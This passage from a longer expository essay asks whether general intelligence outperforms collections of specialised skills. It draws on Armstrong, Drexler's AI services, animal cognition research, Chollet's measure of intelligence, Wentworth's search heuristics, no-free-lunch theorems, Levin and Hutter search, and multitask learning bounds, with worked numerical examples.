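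The essay is about whether a running system can switch between goals. This differs from the usual "orthogonality" thesis, which says that an AI with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The essay treats full flexibility as one end of a trade-off and predicts that real systems will fall somewhere in between. If a system gives up little to be flexible, one general system may win, but if it gives up a lot, a very large number of small specialised systems may win instead. The essay doesn't estimate how much a system would give up. A commenter noted that language models can already pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals that people have. A general system may need to be ready only for those goals, rather than for every conceivable one.

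### When a lopsided mind is more powerful

Stuart Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), used a small numerical example to ask whether the most powerful AI would be general. He imagined three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and set a system's power equal to their product. Multiplying favours balance, because a system that is hopeless at one thing gets little benefit from the others. He then supposed that three different systems take the same effort to build:

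| Social, spatial and scientific ability | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised system is the most powerful, even though the formula favours balance, because the same effort is assumed to give the specialist 110 points of ability and the generalist only 30. If the specialist's two weak abilities stay at 5, its strong one has to reach 40 to match the balanced system and 80 to match the one in the middle. Armstrong gave reasons why high social ability might take little effort to achieve on its own, but he offered the numbers as a possibility, without measurements to support them. The specialist's advantage also depends on its weak abilities. If one of them drops from 5 to 2, its power falls to 1,000, the same as the balanced system's.

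In the comments, Wei Dai asked why, if specialised minds are more effective, species with such minds haven't evolved to fill the niches that people now occupy by learning, such as chemical engineering. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are very specialised, and that people owe much of their success to building on the work of earlier generations. He conceded that a little general understanding and planning seems to help a lot. This suggests that the first few points of general ability may be worth more than his formula implies.

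Armstrong also had to assume that specialists are hard to combine. In his example, joining a system with abilities (100, 5, 5) to one with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5). The combined system takes twice the effort but has a power of 2,205, which is less than either system has alone. If they combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

### A collection of services

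Eric Drexler was far more optimistic about this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which set out his idea of *Comprehensive AI Services*. A service does one kind of job within limits, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Services can use each other's results, and some develop new services. As AI takes over more of research and development, the services cover more tasks, until together they can do whatever people hoped to get from a single superintelligent agent. A service with a narrow job may still need broad knowledge, since a good translator has to know a lot about the world.

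Drexler thought people expect a single agent because they confuse learning with competence. A person uses the same brain to learn a job and to do it. In software, the learning can happen during development, and the finished program can do its job without learning more.

The services that create other services have to handle whatever task comes next, so together they amount to a general learner. Drexler regarded the collection of services as a form of general intelligence, but he objected to the idea that general intelligence has to be one agent with goals of its own.

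Jobs that don't divide neatly are a harder problem. One commenter on Armstrong's essay gave the example of an expedition like Columbus's. One specialist could advise on persuading royalty to fund it, another on inspecting ships and a third on testing the crew. But someone has to decide how much time to spend on each, and each decision affects the others. Drexler's collection could include a service for planning expeditions, but it would have to understand enough about all three subjects to weigh them against each other.

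### Would a long enough list of skills be enough?

Suppose developers built a separate program for each ability people want from AGI. It isn't obvious that the collection would lack anything. Most reasons for wanting generality are reasons for wanting some particular ability, such as mathematical reasoning or carrying out a long project, and developers could add a program for that ability.

The usual answer is that a general system can adapt. Adaptability could also go on the list of abilities, but unlike the other entries, it covers tasks that nobody has thought of.

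How useful the ability to learn is depends on whether new skills help the learner acquire more. Suppose one system has 800 fixed skills, while another starts with 50 and can use each skill to learn one related skill a month. If the new skills can also serve as starting points, the learner's total doubles every month, reaching 800 after four months and 1,600 after five. If only the original 50 can serve as starting points, and each only once, the learner stops at 100. Steady doubling is an optimistic assumption, since many of the new skills would overlap. In either case, the fixed collection is better for a user whose tasks are all covered by the 800 skills and don't change.

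## The case that general intelligence makes its own specialised skills

A system that starts with a few skills and builds the rest when it needs them relies on specialised skills for everyday work, but uses a general process to make them. The online debate about compact and ensemble intelligence, mentioned earlier, shows how this differs from the other two views.

The *compact hypothesis* is that one efficient method works in every domain. Efficiency is part of the claim because random guessing would also eventually solve any problem with a limited number of possible answers. The *ensemble hypothesis* is that no single method works in every domain, or that any such method is hopelessly slow, so a general intelligence has to combine many narrow methods.

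The writer who proposed the two hypotheses meant an ensemble that makes new methods as it needs them, and thought a fixed set impractical because there are too many kinds of problem to prepare for. The commenter who had distinguished these two kinds of ensemble placed people somewhere between them, because people can learn new trades but need many years of education to design affordable bridges that stay up.

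### What a better maker would improve

Suppose a chess player needs 100 hours to learn a new board game well, and then becomes twice as good at learning. She learns the next game in 50 hours, but her chess stays the same because she is still using the skill she had already stored. A better learner reduces the time B it takes to build a skill, but not the time s it takes to use it. In the earlier example, where a skill took 100 minutes to build and saved 4 minutes per use, halving B lowers the break-even number from 25 uses to 12.5, so some skills that weren't worth building before now are.

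If a player used one universal method for everything, improving it would make her better at every game at once, including chess, whereas improving the chess method in a fixed set of methods would help only her chess.

In practice the difference is less clear. She could use her new learning ability to rebuild her chess skill, though that would take more practice. Her skills might also share a resource, such as memory, so improving it could help all of them even if they had no method in common. On all three views, knowledge of particular chess positions won't help with Go, so its failure to transfer is no evidence against a universal method.

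One prediction is that AI will advance much more slowly if intelligence is an ensemble of specialised skills, because progress in one domain would do little for the others. This fits a fixed set of skills better than a general intelligence that makes its own, since improving that intelligence would make every new skill easier to build.

The brain provides some evidence for an ensemble. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, although they still recognise objects. In a very rare condition, people can recognise faces but not objects. Experience shapes these abilities, even if they are inborn. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, while nine-month-olds do better with human faces. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which is hard to explain if every method is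 fixed at birth. But people are only one example of general intelligence, and evolution may have been stuck with an ensemble even if a compact design was possible.

### Inborn and learned modules in animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, apply a version of this view to other animals too. They distinguish *primary modules*, which evolved for a particular problem and develop with much the same content in every member of a species, from *secondary modules*, which an animal learns with effort and practises until they become automatic. A young cat that pounces on small moving objects is using a primary module. Chimpanzees from groups that use tools are using a secondary module when they automatically see a stick as a possible tool, since genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other groups don't see sticks this way. A student's practised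 routine for solving equations is also a secondary module.

Both kinds are fast and take little effort, so a skill that looks automatic isn't necessarily inborn. To test whether it is, researchers can raise an animal with another species or group. If it picks up its foster family's behaviour, that behaviour can't come from a primary module. For example, young macaques raised in a different social setting changed how readily they made peace after a fight, a tendency biologists usually regard as typical of the species.

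Cosmides and Tooby argued that an unguided learner would have too many options to evaluate. Burkart and colleagues think that other animals provide much of the guidance. Young orangutans and marmosets are very wary of objects they haven't seen their mother or another familiar animal handle. This wariness narrows what they try without fixing in advance what they will learn, and it makes useful skills easier to acquire. Learning from others could also explain why only some species evolved large brains, even though most would benefit from being cleverer. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but animals that learn from others can more reliably gain useful skills in return.

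### Does a general factor show a general ability?

If one process builds many skills, an animal with a better version of that process should do well at many tasks. Researchers look for this by giving the same set of tests to many individuals and calculating a *general factor*, a statistical measure of the tendency to do well or badly on all the tests.

In mice, the general factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in scores on tests such as telling smells apart, learning to avoid something unpleasant and finding a way through a maze. The figure for people is about 40%. Mice with a high general factor also do better on tests of reasoning. In a study of 43 mice, differences in fear, general activity and physical abilities such as running speed didn't explain it.

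The results for primates are less consistent. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor, and the results were stable when 86 of them took the tests again two years later. An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children found none in either group. Since people reliably show a general factor, its absence from the children's results suggests that the tests or the analysis may have missed it in the chimpanzees too. Two studies that pooled individuals from several primate species also found no general factor. But when researchers compared averages for 62 species, a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food. Species with larger brains tended to score higher.

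In a commentary on the article by Burkart and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch objected that positive correlations between abilities aren't evidence of one general ability, since separate modules could all work better or worse together, as with people's test scores. Random mutations are usually harmful, and a mutation that affects several abilities tends to make all of them worse, so Arden and Zietsch expect a general factor even in species that have only separate modules. The general factor found across species could come from differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres.

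In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues noted that intelligence also correlates with health and height, which harmful mutations could help explain. They proposed a more direct test, training the supposed general ability to see whether very different abilities improve. Studies of people hadn't established that they do. In mice, training working memory did raise the general factor, mainly by improving attention. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. But attention also helps a mouse perform a task it has already learned, so the experiment doesn't show that training improved the process of building skills.

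A general process could also exist without producing a general factor. Suppose one ape grows up cracking nuts and another catching fish. Each will be good at its own task and poor at the other's, so their scores may not correlate even if both used the same ability to learn. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and avoiding tasks, such as tool use, that some of them may have practised. This advice is sensible, but the reasoning behind it lets supporters of the view account for the results whether or not a general factor appears.

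### Measuring the maker instead of the skill

Chollet's definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* separates the learner, called an *intelligent system*, from the *skill program* it produces. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play video games is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. During testing, the skill program works alone. A chess program that plays brilliantly is evidence of its programmers' intelligence, because they did the work of acquiring the skill.

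In simplified form, the definition is

intelligence = average of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)],

where the average covers the tasks of interest and the different ways training could go. *Value* is how much importance the person measuring gives to a task, and *skill* is how well the finished program performs it.

The other three terms depend on the shortest program that solves the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program's information that the learner has before training. *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives during training, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share still missing given both the untrained learner and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest solution to the training examples also solves the test.

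A small example shows why that solution may fail. Suppose a learner has to sort numbers into "yes" and "no", and training shows that −0.75 is a no and 0.15 is a yes. "Yes if the number is above zero" is a short rule that fits both, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is yes. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the yes and 0.65 away from the no. To handle new cases, a learner may have to keep information it didn't need for the old ones.

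Suppose two learners reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. The first scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A system that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, however well it performed, because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

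Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for real tasks, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program in every case. The formula also leaves out how much computation a learner uses. A learner that mastered chess from ten games but needed a century of computing to do it would score extremely well. Chollet lists computation, time and energy as possible additions, and any measure of when general search is worth the resources it uses would have to include them.

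The definition doesn't show that intelligence works by making narrow skills, either, because a skill program is a fixed copy of what a system can do on one task. If the compact hypothesis were true, a fixed copy of the universal method would also count as a skill program.

### How a general search could make its own guides

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested part of how a general intelligence could make its own specialised skills. He describes *general-purpose search* as a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. Trying complete plans one by one would take far too long, so the search needs *heuristics*, rules of thumb about where to look. These tend to be specialised. A rule for finding a road won't help anyone moderate an online debate, so each new task may need new heuristics, which raises the question of whether the search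 can produce them itself.

Wentworth answers that a general procedure can produce the rules. It drops some of the constraints that make a problem hard, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the original.

Suppose a program is looking for the shortest way out of a maze and has reached a junction. The left corridor leads after 4 metres to a spot 3 metres west and 4 metres south of the exit. The right corridor leads after 2 metres to a spot 6 metres west and 8 metres south of it. If the program ignores the walls, the shortest way from each spot to the exit is a straight line, with a length of

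√(3² + 4²) = 5 metres on the left and √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres on the right.

Adding the distance along each corridor gives estimates of 4 + 5 = 9 metres and 2 + 10 = 12 metres, so the program explores the left corridor first. If a detour around walls raises the left estimate above 12 metres, the program switches to the right corridor. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimates are never too high. If the program finds an 11-metre route on the left, it can stop, because every route on the right is at least 12 metres long.

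People seem to plan in a similar way. Someone organising a trip to the supermarket may at first consider only when she has time, ignoring the route, the petrol and the frozen food. That rules out most of the week at once. She then picks a shop near where she will be that day and works out the other details later.

The guides depend on the surroundings much more than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for almost any pair of places on a road map, and a busy person can start with her calendar whether she is planning a meeting or a holiday. The search can also run itself on smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first search for a route to San Francisco, then save that route for later trips.

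This shows that a general method can make specialised guides, but a guide is less than a finished skill, because the program in the maze still has to do some searching. Storing the answers to common smaller problems comes closer to compiling a skill. The procedure also has to drop enough constraints to make the problem much easier, but not so many that the answer gives little guidance. In a very winding maze, for example, straight-line distance can lead the search into one dead end after another.

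A critic of Wentworth's argument thought search would play only a small part in capable AI systems. A system that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the quality of the result depends mostly on whatever proposed those plans. Wentworth replied that the search itself can produce good heuristics, but he also thought most people rely on stored answers most of the time. The two positions are compatible if a system searches mainly when a problem is unfamiliar and otherwise uses stored skills.

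In this account, the process that builds specialised skills is itself a single method that works in many domains. The compact hypothesis could therefore be true of that process even if it is false of everyday skills.

### When is a general maker worth having?

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, has argued that general intelligence is overkill for simple problems. In his view, it is an algorithm that can plan with any new concept straight away, without trial and error. If people forgot everything about noughts and crosses and then heard the rules again, they could beat an opponent who moved at random after an hour's thought. They could see that the centre square is valuable without playing a practice game.

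Ruthenis thinks this algorithm is useful only when it can draw on a rich world model and many heuristics. If it were useful without them, he argues, the small neural networks of the 1990s would have learned it, and programmers would have discovered it and used it for everything from calculators to image recognition. He also believes that a mind either has the algorithm or lacks it, so he expects AI systems to change abruptly when they acquire it.

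The main objection is that general methods are old, simple and inefficient, and that most of the progress comes from the specialised methods and concepts that accumulate around them. Researchers have been writing general planning programs since the 1950s, but a sorting program still uses a dedicated routine because it needs much less computation. Other animals may think with much the same algorithm as people but have fewer concepts to apply it to, because they have no language to pass on what earlier generations learned. On this account, human abilities grew gradually, without a threshold.

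Ruthenis's critic thought language and culture were enough to explain the gap between humans and animals. Ruthenis granted that animals might have the algorithm, but replied that language is useful only to a mind that can plan with the new concepts it brings. The noughts and crosses example can't show which of them is right, because people who had forgotten the game would still know about taking turns, making lines and blocking an opponent.

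Both agree that general reasoning achieves little without a lot of knowledge, and the case for a maker of skills depends only on that part of Ruthenis's argument. The maker itself takes time to develop. If it takes 1,000 hours and then saves 50 hours on each skill, it breaks even after 20 skills, so a creature that needs only five would do better without it. A rich world model makes the maker more worthwhile if it lets the creature learn more skills or saves more time on each.

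### What would count against it

Every learner makes skills in a loose sense, since even a program that memorises the answers to a thousand questions has acquired a thousand skills. The thesis is worth testing only in a stronger form, in which one process builds skills for many task families, and each finished skill is useful mainly in its own family and runs without the process that built it.

Suppose volunteers spend a year learning ten very different tasks, and this improves whatever general process they have. Researchers then time them on an unrelated eleventh task and retest a skill they had mastered years earlier. Compared with people who didn't have the training, the three views predict:

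| View | Learning the new task | Performing the old skill |
|---|---|---|
| One universal method | Faster | Better |
| A maker of skills | Faster | No change |
| A fixed set of skills | No change | No change |

An immediate improvement in the old skill would count against the idea that general intelligence makes specialised skills, unless the training had also improved something that all skills share, such as attention. Faster learning would count against the idea of a fixed set of skills, but only if the eleventh task was unrelated to the others. If it and an earlier task were both card games, the volunteers might be reusing what they knew about cards. No change in either the old skill or the speed of learning would be harder to interpret, because a general process could exist without improving through training.

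Researchers can also interfere with the general process by giving people a second task that occupies their attention. This should disrupt a beginner much more than an expert. If it disrupted both equally, the expert's skill would still depend on general reasoning rather than on a specialised method built by practice. In trained neural networks, researchers can look inside for separate methods, and finding one method behind very different abilities would count against the thesis.

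Uneven performance is poor evidence for or against the view that a general intelligence makes its own specialised skills. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, argues that a highly capable AI system may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a high IQ test score doesn't show broad ability. A system that makes its own skills would be uneven until it had made them all, but so would a system with a fixed set of skills, since it can't add the ones it lacks. It would be more informative to let the system try to learn the tasks it fails and measure how quickly it improves.

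The thesis would also be in doubt if a system stored nothing, searched afresh every time and still matched its rivals on quality and cost. Cheaper computing alone wouldn't bring this about, because if the build cost B, the general method's cost g and the specialist's running cost s all halve, the break-even number B / (g − s) stays the same. Stored skills would lose their advantage only if the cost of general search fell almost to that of running a finished skill.

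## How many kinds of problem can one method solve well?

The no-free-lunch theorems that Goldfeder and colleagues cite seem to rule out any method for making skills that works well on every kind of problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the version that applies to search.

They start with a finite set X of possible answers and a finite set Y of scores. A problem is a function f that gives each answer a score. A search algorithm tries one answer at a time and uses all the scores so far to choose the next answer, without trying the same one twice. After m tries it has a list of m scores, d. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

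Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum covers every possible function f from X to Y. If all these functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any particular list of scores. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for every algorithm.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs and two outputs. Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, and each either contains a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. Ann and Ben may each open two boxes. Ann always opens A and then B. Ben opens A first, then C if A was empty or B if A had a prize.

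| Contents of A, B, C | What Ann sees | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible lists appears twice in Ann's column and twice in Ben's, and both find a prize in six of the eight arrangements. Ben does better when the only prize is in C, and Ann when it is in B. No other plan would change the totals, because half of the arrangements that fit what a player has seen have a prize in any given unopened box. For the same reason, someone who has opened A and B and has to guess what is in C will be right half the time under any rule.

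One odd consequence of the theorem is that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill.

In their no-free-lunch theorem, Wolpert and Macready count how many different answers an algorithm tries and exclude measures such as running time. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument that a general system has to spread its time and energy too thinly. It also applies to specialists. A specialist does better on its own tasks and worse on the remaining functions, but the worse results don't matter if nobody needs to solve those functions.

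### Why real problems are different

The tie depends on how often each arrangement occurs. Suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to match, so that the contents change at most once along the row. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, leaving six arrangements. If these are equally likely, Ben finds a prize in five of them and Ann in only four, because after an empty box, a box further away is more likely to hold a prize than the one next to it. In the two excluded arrangements, Ann finds a prize both times and Ben only once.

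Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody faces all functions equally often, but they argue that this alone doesn't help. Someone who knows that the boxes follow a pattern, but not which pattern, can't tell whether to copy Ann or Ben. The designer has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. Ann and Ben can also tie on average when some functions are more likely than others. For example, if exactly one box contains a prize and it is equally likely to be any of the three, each of them finds it two times in three.

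*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume, in real situations, that all observations are equally possible. It argues that a learner can assume the world has some structure without specifying what kind. The learner then prefers the simplest theory that fits the data.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this more precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

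They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which shows why nobody can learn from noise. If a dataset has a million random yes-or-no labels and a classifier's program is 10,000 bits long, then, ignoring some small terms, the classifier can save at most about 10,000 of the million bits needed to write down the labels, or 1%. It can do better than guessing only by storing labels in its program.

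Real labels are much easier to compress than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues showed this with trained networks, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into images, with one image per row and one pixel per column, and gave these to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though their built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together was useless for this data. Even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a preference for simplicity suits a very wide range of problems, and that a single flexible learner with this preference can handle many of them.

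That is good evidence that real datasets aren't like the theorem's average, but weaker evidence that simplicity explains why learning works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems concern the whole set of models a learner can choose from. If that set is simple enough, a model's results on the training data are probably a good guide to its results on new data. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of the one model a learner picks. Goldblum and colleagues' calculated guarantees are tight only if simple models fit the data, which is an assumption about the world.

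The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A pattern that is short to describe in one language may be long in another, so choosing a language means choosing an *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some solutions before it has seen the data. Some of the simplicity may also come from people's decisions about what to measure and how to organise it. A preference for simplicity doesn't help everywhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others, who found that the bias of a standard type of network was nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This seems to conflict with the results on airline delays, although a network can predict well without being the best choice.

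One way around the problem is to have many learners and pick the best for each task. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could choose among 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples. The chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples, with a probability above 99%. The test needs so few examples because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. They call the procedure impractical because someone would still have to build and run all 100 million models.

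### Searching through every program

If nobody knows a problem's structure, a computer could in principle try every method for solving it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to do this in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces the idea with an example of two programs, either of which might be faster. Running both at half speed and stopping when one finishes takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

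*Levin search* does the same with all possible programs. It gives a program of length L bits a share of 2^−L of the running time, so short programs get more time than long ones, and it checks every answer that comes out. If some program of L bits finds the solution, and running it and checking the answer takes time t, then the search succeeds within about

t × 2^L.

For a program with L = 20 bits and t = 1 second, this is 2^20 = 1,048,576 seconds, or about 12 days. For 30 bits it is 34 years. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, so the search would take far too long to find most useful programs.

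Now suppose that experience with similar problems has taught the searcher which instructions tend to be useful, and that with this bias, 3 bits are enough to describe the same program. Each bit removed from the description halves the search time, so the search now takes 2^3 × 1 = 8 seconds. The program's chance of being right has risen from about one in a million to one in eight.

The probabilities of all programs can't add up to more than one, so a bias that makes some programs easier to find makes others harder to find. If the bias lengthens another solution from 20 bits to 30, finding it takes 34 years instead of 12 days. The searcher can limit the damage by spending half its time on the original search, so a bad bias at most doubles the search time. Finding the favoured program would then take 16 seconds, still far less than 12 days.

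The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to Levin search. If the scores are random, the shortest program that produces the best answer will usually be about as long as the answer itself, so the search is no better than trying every answer. Search also has a much larger overhead than prediction. A mixture of 2^20 predictors, of the kind described earlier, does at most 20 bits worse than the best of them, while Levin search may take 2^20 times as long as the best program.

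In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber built a searcher that learns its bias from earlier tasks. The hard task was to find a program that generates the moves for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 30 discs need more than a billion. Within a week on an ordinary computer, the searcher couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three discs.

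Schmidhuber then had the searcher start with an easier problem, writing n ones followed by n twos. In about 0.3 days it found and stored a short program that works for any n. It then found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi in about three more days. The new program began by making the instructions in the stored one more likely, which made the search for the rest about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber estimated that the search would otherwise have taken several years. The searcher then reused the finished program on every puzzle up to 30 discs.

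The solutions for writing ones and twos and for moving discs both work by calling themselves on a smaller version of the problem, though the tasks seem unrelated. Schmidhuber chose the easier task because he hoped it would teach this trick, and he also raised the probability of some useful instructions by hand. The experiment shows that a general search can store what it finds and use it to search faster. It doesn't show how often earlier tasks will help this much. In the same experiment, the solutions for small values of n didn't help the search find the general program for ones and twos.

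### A method that is almost as fast as any specialist

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^L. His algorithm spends 10% of its time searching through all possible mathematical proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem within a certain time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

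If p is any program with such a proof, and t is its time limit on the input, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 × t + d × (time to calculate t) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The limit is usually quick to calculate, so on large enough inputs the general algorithm takes about five times as long as the best specialist with a proof. Nobody has to know the specialist in advance. If there is a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers that mathematicians haven't discovered yet, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find it and use it.

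The difficulty is the constant c. It is about 40 × 2^(l+1) steps, multiplied by a term that grows with l², where l is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 100 bits, about 12 characters, the first factor alone is about 10^32 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take more than three million years to complete them. Schmidhuber cites Levin's view that numbers as large as 2^500 are, for practical purposes, infinite.

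Hutter's algorithm, as written, restarts its proof search for every input, so it faces this delay on every use. If it stored the program it found, it would face the delay only once. The repeated delay makes even a nearly optimal general method a poor replacement for stored skills, although it might be a way to produce them if the delay were much shorter.

### Patterns that a predictor can't learn

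Levin's and Hutter's methods can check that an answer is right before giving it. A predictor can't check its prediction until the outcome occurs, so it faces a stricter limit.

For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every digit. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the one the predictor rates as more likely. Suppose a predictor first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same rule produces a different sequence that the better predictor always gets wrong.

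Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It challenges *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, which treats Solomonoff induction, an idealised mixture of all computable predictors, as proof that general learning is possible. The ideal can learn every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. Developers can build approximations, but each loses the generality that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learner has restrictive assumptions, and that it is more helpful to ask which assumptions suit the data.

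In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg worked out how complex a powerful predictor has to be. Every predictor fails on some sequence that isn't much more complex than the predictor itself. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 50 bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 100,000 bits has to be roughly 100,000 bits long itself, even with unlimited data and computation.

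This rules out a short, elegant program that can learn everything complicated, but a short program might still be able to learn everything people want to predict. Legg also showed that a predictor can learn some sequences that are vastly more complex than itself. The weather doesn't depend on what a forecaster's program predicts, but an opponent in a game might read a program and do the opposite of what it predicts, so the limit could matter in competition.

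### How much do related tasks share?

A general learner that can't succeed at everything may still save effort on related tasks, as in the earlier example of the 20 office jobs. Jonathan Baxter's theory of learning from several tasks, published in 2000, gives a bound on the number of examples. Up to a constant factor, a system that learns n tasks together needs about

a + b/n examples per task.

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew everything the tasks have in common, and b is the number needed to learn the common part. The tasks share b between them, so each task's share shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

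Suppose a program has to recognise bird species in photographs. Learning about feathers, beaks and lighting takes b = 10,000 photographs, and after that each species takes a = 50. One species alone needs 10,050 photographs. If the program learns 100 species together, the average is 50 + 10,000/100 = 150 per species, or 15,000 in total, while 100 separate programs would need 1,005,000. With 1,000 species the average drops to 60, and it never falls below 50. Once the program has learned enough species, a new one of the same sort needs only about 50 photographs.

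The bound assumes that the tasks come from the same source and that one shared part suits them all. If half of the 100 tasks are about birds and half are about spoken words, with nothing in common, each group has to learn its own shared part. If the word tasks need as many examples as the bird tasks, both for the shared part and for each task's own part, every task takes 50 + 10,000/50 = 250 examples. If all 100 tasks are unrelated, each needs the full 10,050 examples. Forcing unrelated tasks to use one small shared part doesn't avoid this, because even the best compromise may be bad at every task.

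Baxter's theory doesn't identify exactly which information the shared part should contain. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) answers this question for models that predict the next word. Suppose the world is in one of a finite number of states. The model converts the state into an internal code and predicts the next word from the code and the text so far. It may use the same code for several states, which saves space but loses information.

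Dalla Riva proved that, for a given way of encoding states, the lowest possible loss is the unavoidable uncertainty about the next word plus an excess. The excess is zero if and only if states with the same code have the same next-word probabilities in virtually every context in the training data. A general model with the lowest possible loss must therefore give two states different codes if any of its tasks depends on the difference between them, while a specialist can ignore differences that don't matter to its own task.

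Suppose the weather is warm or cold and wet or dry, and all four combinations are equally likely. A model that only answers questions about umbrellas needs two codes, one for wet and one for dry. If half of the questions are about coats, the model needs four. With only the two umbrella codes, it would guess the answer to every coat question, a loss of 1 bit each time, or 0.5 bits on average over all questions.

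Each additional independent yes-or-no question doubles the number of codes, so 20 such questions need about a million. But any one of those codes can be stored in only 20 bits, and a question about facts the model already encodes adds no codes. The extra resources that generality requires therefore depend on how much the tasks overlap, as in Baxter's bound.

The theorem assumes that the model's parameters are fixed and that the model makes the best possible use of its code. It doesn't prove that training will find such a code. Dalla Riva checked the formula on small collections of text in several languages, where every quantity can be calculated exactly, but this gives little evidence of how close large models come to the ideal.

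Splitting the model into internal experts doesn't remove the requirement as long as its parameters stay fixed. Adding information to the prompt doesn't help either if the model's code merges the states that matter. If people start asking about wind after training, the model may have the same problem as the warehouse robot that never recorded which boxes were damp. Adapting the parameters to each new task changes the code, so the theorem no longer limits what the system can do over time. A system that can build new skills could therefore start with a small code and add distinctions as it needs them.

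### Which claims survive

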